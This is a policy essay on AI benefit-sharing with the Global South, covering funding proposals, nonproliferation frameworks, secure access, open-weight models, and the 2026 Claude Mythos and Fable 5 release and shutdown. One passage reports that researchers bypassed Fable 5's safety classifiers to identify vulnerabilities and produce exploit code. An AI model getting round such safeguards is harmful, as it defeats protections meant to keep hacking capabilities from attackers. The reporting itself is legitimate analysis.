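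A country can use AI without its own data centre, but a hospital that receives a free diagnostic model still needs a working scanner, digital records and a doctor who can tell when the model is wrong. The Tony Blair Institute's *Powering AI in the Global South* advises countries with very weak infrastructure, such as Chad and Sudan, to focus on energy and connectivity and to share compute with their neighbours.

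Dennis and colleagues would also start with digital infrastructure, along with narrow applications for health, farming and public services. Internet cables are useful whatever happens to AI, and a model that only recognises diseased cassava leaves would be of little use to terrorists. They also favour sharing some defensive tools, such as systems that detect outbreaks early. As a precedent, the United States gives other governments, including China's, tracking data that helps prevent satellite collisions, which makes everyone safer.

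### A share of the money

Cash lets recipients decide what they need, so a government can spend it on AI or on clean water. This makes it a good fit for inclusive growth. It spreads dangerous capabilities only indirectly, if someone uses it to buy chips or hire engineers. But its value for self-determination is limited, because even a country with plenty of money can't buy advanced chips if the seller's government refuses a licence.

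One way to raise the money is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and others proposed in 2019. AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold, which might be set at, for example, 1% of the world's economic output. A company would then owe nothing until it made more than $1 trillion in profit in a year. Dennis and colleagues think the promise should be legally binding from the start, because companies may find it easy to make while the profits are hypothetical.

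OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and planned to pass anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in October 2025, although the non-profit kept a large stake in the company.

Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends abroad. They have the legal power to do this but a poor record of giving aid. In 2023 only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on aid. Voters who are losing work to AI may be even less willing to send the proceeds abroad.

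Dennis and colleagues also ask whether each country should receive the same amount or a share proportional to its population. If $10 billion were divided equally among the UN's 193 members, each would receive about $52 million, or around $5,000 per person in Tuvalu and less than four cents per person in India. A split by population would give everyone about $1.20, and neither formula accounts for need.

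Velasco and colleagues compared nine existing funds, including Gavi and the Green Climate Fund, to work out how a fund for AI might operate. They suggest that no contributor should hold more than 20% of the votes, however much it pays. Donors would top up the fund every three to five years, and it would keep enough in reserve to cover a year of planned spending.

A country would first draw up an investment case covering data, algorithms and compute. Independent experts and a board would then review it for technical quality, ethics and signs of capture by a narrow interest. An approved plan would usually get 12 months of funding, with more to follow if the results were good. This proposal is much more detailed than Ho and colleagues' sketch of the Frontier AI Collaborative, but Velasco and colleagues call it a preliminary design and say that nobody has yet tested which AI financing methods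 work in poorer countries.

They also acknowledge the case for spending less. Money for AI may come out of budgets for health or schools, where the returns are more predictable, and a country that waits may get better technology for less. But a country that waits too long could fall further behind. As a compromise, they propose adapting foreign models rather than competing at the frontier, since adaptation is getting cheaper while frontier training is getting more expensive. This is also safer for everyone else, because it strengthens local industry without creating another frontier developer.

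Funding so far is modest. Current AI, a partnership launched at the 2025 Paris summit to pay for public datasets and open tools, began with $400 million. Two months later, leaders in Kigali proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund. The UN Secretary-General also proposed a Global Fund for AI that year.

### Nonproliferation as part of the benefit

Another line of work at Oxford tries to address sharing and restriction together. *Voice and Access in AI* (Adan, Trager and colleagues, 2024) looks for ways to give the "Global AI Majority" more access to AI and more influence over it while meeting the security and commercial concerns of frontier AI states. It identifies the familiar barriers of compute, data and talent, and examines how AI's dual-use nature leads frontier states to adopt restrictive policies.

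*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) defines benefit sharing as fair access to AI's opportunities and gains "under conditions of safety". Its three pillars are redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Nonproliferation is therefore one of the benefits in this framework, whereas in most of the bargains from 2023 and 2024 a country receives benefits in exchange for restraint.

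This has some merit, since misuse would harm poorer countries too. But a frontier AI state could also use the definition to withhold its best models, transfer very little and claim to have delivered one of the three pillars. The framework makes most sense if the other two pillars are equally compulsory.

Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) offers the Indian hosts of the February 2026 AI summit more specific ideas from a workshop that contributed to the framework. The largest is a public infrastructure for AI, modelled on India's digital payments system. India's national supercomputers could host the first hub, which would offer compute credits, multilingual models and training to partner countries.

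The workshop also proposed that researchers from the Global Majority lead a review of how AI was helping and harming people there. It called for countries to form coalitions around shared needs, such as compute or skills, instead of dividing into North and South. And it suggested borrowing from global health, where patent pools let several manufacturers make cheap versions of a medicine. Patent pools may help less with AI, because a drug patent discloses the molecule, while much of what makes a frontier model valuable, including its weights, is secret rather than patented.

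Most of these proposals carry little risk, because they involve datasets, training and small, efficient models. The exception is a clause that would commit the summit's signatories to open-weight models. Openly releasing a small translation model is harmless, but without an upper limit on capability, the clause would conflict with the framework's third pillar. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) suggests setting a limit through tiers of release based on a model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its use, which would require someone to test each model before its release.

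## Would sharing the benefits make the restrictions fair?

A country could get plenty of money and technology from these proposals and still have a reasonable complaint. Its hospitals might depend on a model that a foreign government can switch off. Or foreign officials might decide, without consulting the country, which capabilities are too dangerous for it to have. A fair arrangement might therefore need to give countries secure access and a say in what is restricted, as well as a share of the gains.

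A country can have any one of these without the others. A yearly payment gives it a share of the gains but no access to AI. A long contract makes access to a model secure, but the provider may charge so much that it keeps most of the gains. A seat on the committee that restricts models gives a country a say in the restrictions, even if it can't afford to use any of the models.

Giving governments a say in the restrictions is the most contentious of the three. Anyone who thinks a model could help make a pandemic virus will not want 193 governments to vote on its release. But governments could have a say without having a veto or being given the model, through a right to see the evidence for a restriction, to challenge the restriction before an independent body, and to have that body review it after a fixed time. The argument that poor countries would suffer most from a disaster also supports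 giving them a part in judging the danger.

| Proposal | Share of the gains | Secure access | Say in what is restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Cheap or adapted AI, with help for education and infrastructure | Limited to what it can build, or what companies and governments will sell | Left open, along with the voting rules |
| Chips for Peace | Chips, frontier AI and a share of its benefits | Lost if a member breaks the rules | Recipients steer the choice of benefits |
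| Secure Chips Agreement | Only the chance to buy chips | Fairly firm for a country with certified regulation | Little, since chip-making countries grant the permission |
| Allied partnership | For allies that contribute | Through a central service or monitored copies | Consultation, with Washington deciding |
| Windfall Clause | Part of any enormous profits | None | None |
| Velasco and colleagues' fund | Grants for data, algorithms and compute | Usually 12 months of funding at a time | Votes only on the fund's own business |

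Most of the proposals would give recipients some share of the gains but very little say in decisions. Chips for Peace would consult recipients the most, though mainly about what they will receive.

### Why sharing can leave power where it was

In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object even to the term "benefit-sharing". They write that "sharing" may be another name for dependency, and that "benefits" hides the fact that some of the profits came from extracting other people's resources. Wiaterek also helped write the Oxford framework for benefit sharing, so at least one of these critics wants the idea to work.

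Wiaterek and Snoeij point to two precedents. In global health, researchers in rich countries use genetic resources from poorer ones, for instance to develop products against pandemics. Several international agreements call for the countries of origin to receive some of the benefits, but Wiaterek and Snoeij say this usually doesn't happen. In space, the United Nations called for exploration to benefit all humankind, yet most countries still can't use space technology to advance their economies and have to put up with the politics of the major powers.

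The article is short and doesn't measure either failure. Its argument is more convincing as a claim about power than as a claim about welfare. A country that receives vaccines every year may be much healthier and still have no vaccine factory and no influence over what factories abroad make next. The argument would be too strong as a claim about welfare, since Gavi has helped to vaccinate a great many children.

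Rivalry between the United States and China makes this worse. Each has reason to favour countries that might take its side, and those countries feel more pressure when they choose a supplier. Foreign aid involves a similar contest, but Wiaterek and Snoeij note that middle powers are less able to supply AI than aid, so recipients have fewer alternatives. They accept that sharing led by the United States might help in the near term, but worry that it would concentrate power further and leave recipients with no more leverage than before.

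They propose finding countries that can bargain. Their main example is India, which is OpenAI's second-largest market and a country where Google wants to grow. India might demand both access to the best models and the means to build its own. Chad could hardly make the same demands, so the approach will help large countries first unless they also bargain for small ones.

Dennis and colleagues describe how a frontier AI state might use sharing to coerce others. It could restrict a technology that the market would have spread anyway, then offer to ease the restriction in return for concessions. It could let a country build its public services around a foreign model and later threaten to withdraw it. Even safety conditions set in good faith, such as monitoring built into shared compute, would limit what recipients could do on their own.

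They also expect governments to be least willing to share the most useful capabilities, because these often have the greatest strategic value. A government may leave them out of the offer, or offer them only where doing so extends its influence.

### Who got Claude Mythos

Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a useful test because a company had to choose who could have the model. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave it to organisations that would use its hacking capabilities to find and fix security holes in important software. The launch partners Anthropic named, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, were all headquartered in the United States. Over 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

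In early June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. The Free Press Journal listed India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea among the new countries. Of these, only India is in the Global South. According to 9to5Mac, the Financial Times reported that the new group included Samsung and NATO, and every newcomer had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before using the model.

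Anthropic looked for organisations whose code could be attacked with catastrophic results, and estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a model that few can safely have. It also helps people outside the programme, because a repair to Linux protects servers in Lagos as well as Seattle. But Malawi has only about 20 million people, so an attack on a power company there could not affect 100 million, even though the company's software may be just as vulnerable.

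On 9 June the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model of the same class. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 went on general release with safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of trusted Glasswing partners. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitor Fable 5's conversations and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

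Anthropic now restricted one set of abilities instead of the whole model, so an agricultural researcher in Kenya could use the rest. This was much fairer to outsiders than the April arrangement. The restriction mainly hurt people who defend computer systems but were not in the programme, since their legitimate work often looks like an attack.

The general release lasted three days. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees, from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. Stanciuc (2026) described the order as a reversal in *US order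 to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*.

Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities, in one case with code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company known for open-weight models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the danger was small, but if its tests were right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get elsewhere.

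The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 became available again the next day. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5 returned first to a set of American organisations, which the government had approved on 26 June. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for other partners in the US and abroad.

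The shutdown is weak evidence of coercion, because there is no sign that Washington used it to demand anything from another country, but it is much better evidence that access is insecure. Hundreds of millions of people lost a commercial product within hours, for reasons they could not examine or contest. Americans lost it too, but only because Anthropic could not tell which users were American. With better identity checks, a similar order would cut off only foreigners, and fewer American voters would have a reason to complain.

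### Making access harder to withdraw

Four months earlier, *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* had warned that access to AI was "fragile and reversible". Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues wrote the paper for T7, the group of think tanks that advises the G7 club of rich democracies. They ask the G7 to guarantee safe and durable access to compute, data, models and platforms. They want binding access rights, continuity clauses, protection for countries' control over their data, and infrastructure that several countries share or govern together.

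A continuity clause might require a supplier to give 90 days' notice, or to keep an older model running while the customer moves elsewhere. This would help if the supplier went bankrupt or raised its prices. It would have done little on 12 June, because a contract with Anthropic can't overrule an order from the US government. The government itself would have to promise continued access, and another party would need a way to penalise it for breaking that promise. Bioni and colleagues call for enforceable guarantees but don't say who would enforce them.

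Joint infrastructure relies less on promises. If a dozen governments own a data centre together, no single supplier can close it, although the data centre may still need American chips, and licences to replace them. The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank works on a similar principle. An AI version might keep a capable model, and enough compute to run it, for countries that lose their usual access. Unlike uranium, the model would need replacing every few months to stay useful, and its weights would be a target for theft.

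Any guarantee also conflicts with safety at some point. The main safety advantage of hosted access is that it can be withdrawn, so the guarantee would have to separate good reasons for withdrawal from bad ones. For example, it could allow a provider to suspend a user caught designing a pathogen but forbid a government to suspend a whole country over a trade dispute. Most real cases would be less clear, as the Amazon report was. Somebody would have to judge the evidence, and if only the supplying government can do that, the guarantee would offer little protection.

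Representation also affects whether the restrictions are fair. Dennis and colleagues suggest "Sharing Governance" as a further form of benefit sharing, so that people in developing countries help write safety rules as well as receive technology. Bioni and colleagues want the G7 to treat countries in the Global South as active partners and to support the UN's AI bodies, where those countries have seats. They also want common rules for government purchases of AI that developing economies can meet.

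Still, the paper is addressed to a group with no members from the Global South. Its most ambitious idea is a partnership of "like-minded economies" to build frontier models, starting with a shared compute cluster for public-interest research. That would give countries such as Canada and Japan an alternative to American suppliers. Other countries would still be customers, though they might benefit from having one more supplier.

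### Whether open-weight models make sharing redundant

Another objection is that nobody needs to organise benefit-sharing because AI is spreading without it. Prices have fallen, and people in over 150 countries have downloaded open-weight language models, such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times. Dennis and colleagues take this objection seriously and add that most people will never need to build their own model to benefit from one.

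Open-weight models have also stayed fairly close to the best closed ones. They were less than a year behind in November 2025, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). If that remains true, a country shut out of the strongest model can download a comparable one within about a year.

Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, reports that many African developers have already turned to Chinese open-weight models, which have no per-use fee. Alibaba's Qwen has the most adapted versions on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with over 150,000. Google's models come second with 83,000.

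The developer of Sunflower, a multilingual Ugandan model, built it on Qwen 3 but used Google's open-weight Gemma for newer work. The smaller Gemma models cost about the same to train and need less compute to run. They also fit on phones and can handle speech, which matters where many people can't read. Munga concludes that such developers are choosing a product rather than siding with China. The developer also had a kind of independence that didn't require a treaty, since it could change suppliers without asking either one and keep using the old model in the meantime.

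The World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026), whose author works for the AI company Reflection, compares this to owning a home instead of renting one. The comparison slightly overstates users' independence, because people who download a model still need chips and electricity, and they depend on somebody else to release the next one. Alibaba could stop publishing weights at any time. People who had downloaded Qwen 3 would still have it, but it would soon be out of date.

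People can also have access to a model without benefiting much from it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body, made this point in a November 2026 brief. As UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises it, models perform much worse in many underrepresented languages, and in some of them users can get around the safety protections more easily. For example, someone who speaks only Wolof would benefit little from a free model that gives poor medical advice in that language.

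The panel says a country can use existing AI systems, adapt open ones or build its own, and it doesn't conclude that every country needs a frontier model. It says narrow tools have already produced documented benefits in health and farming. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's view that countries can adapt language models at modest cost with rented compute and good local data. The panel found that data is the most reusable investment but currently attracts the least money.

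So the objection that benefit-sharing is redundant is strong for ordinary models, which companies and volunteers already supply. It is weak for most of the other things countries need to use AI, such as datasets in small languages, trained staff and competent institutions, which someone still has to pay for. The objection also fails for any capabilities that governments successfully restrict, since companies can't legally sell them. If those capabilities reach everyone within a year anyway, the restriction would harm excluded countries less, but it would also be less effective.

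Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so it offers the most secure access of any option but is also the hardest to contain if it proves dangerous. This is awkward for anyone who wants both fairness and nonproliferation. *Beyond the Binary* proposes withholding or restricting a model when there are credible threats of misuse. That seems right for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, but somebody must decide which threats are credible, and a developer in Kampala has reason to worry if everyone making that decision works for her competitors.

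Time limits on the restrictions might ease the conflict. A company that withholds a model's hacking skills for nine months gives defenders time to fix their software. Once comparable open-weight models appear, there is little reason left to exclude other countries from the original. Biological capabilities are harder to handle this way, because people can't gain immunity that quickly. A fair rule could therefore set short limits for some dangers and long ones for others, with a review before each extension.

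### What governments did in 2026

The United States has promised AI exports while also restricting them. Its 2025 AI Action Plan calls for selling partners the full American "technology stack", from chips to applications. In 2026 the government barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models for more than two weeks, then in November imposed licence requirements for chip exports to Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. When Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in September and November, their talks on AI focused on frontier AI, according to Munga. She argues that Washington is neglecting the contest over whose models the rest of the world uses.

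China has delivered more AI technology that people can download. Its companies published the weights of strong models, and developers across the Global South used them. This is a real transfer of technology, but it is a business decision that doesn't commit the companies to future releases. In July, China also hosted a high-level meeting on AI governance in Shanghai, where the UN Secretary-General spoke at the opening.

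Neither the United States nor China has given up much of its lead. According to The Next Web's July summary (2026) of the UN panel's preliminary report, about three-quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers is in the United States and roughly 15% is in China, which leaves about 10% for the rest of the world.

Governments in the Global South have mostly worked on building their own capacity and gaining a voice. The June shutdown prompted calls in India to speed up work on sovereign AI, meaning AI under the country's own control. India's national pool of GPUs is a step towards this, although the chips come from abroad. The UN panel favours a Global AI Fund to help countries that can't afford anything similar.

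In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) argues that the fund could deepen the dependency it is meant to reduce. If the biggest technology companies contribute compute, models and training, countries will get more AI but also rely more on those companies. He quotes the panel's own warning that countries using foreign systems risk "losing practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". His objection is reasonable, but it applies less to cash. If a fund paid for local datasets and for engineers to adapt open-weight models, a country would still have the datasets and adapted models if a donor withdrew.

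Barbados, a country of fewer than 300,000 people, co-hosted a summit on AI safety with the UN in Bridgetown on 23 November, but it has no vote on which models the US government will let Barbadians use.
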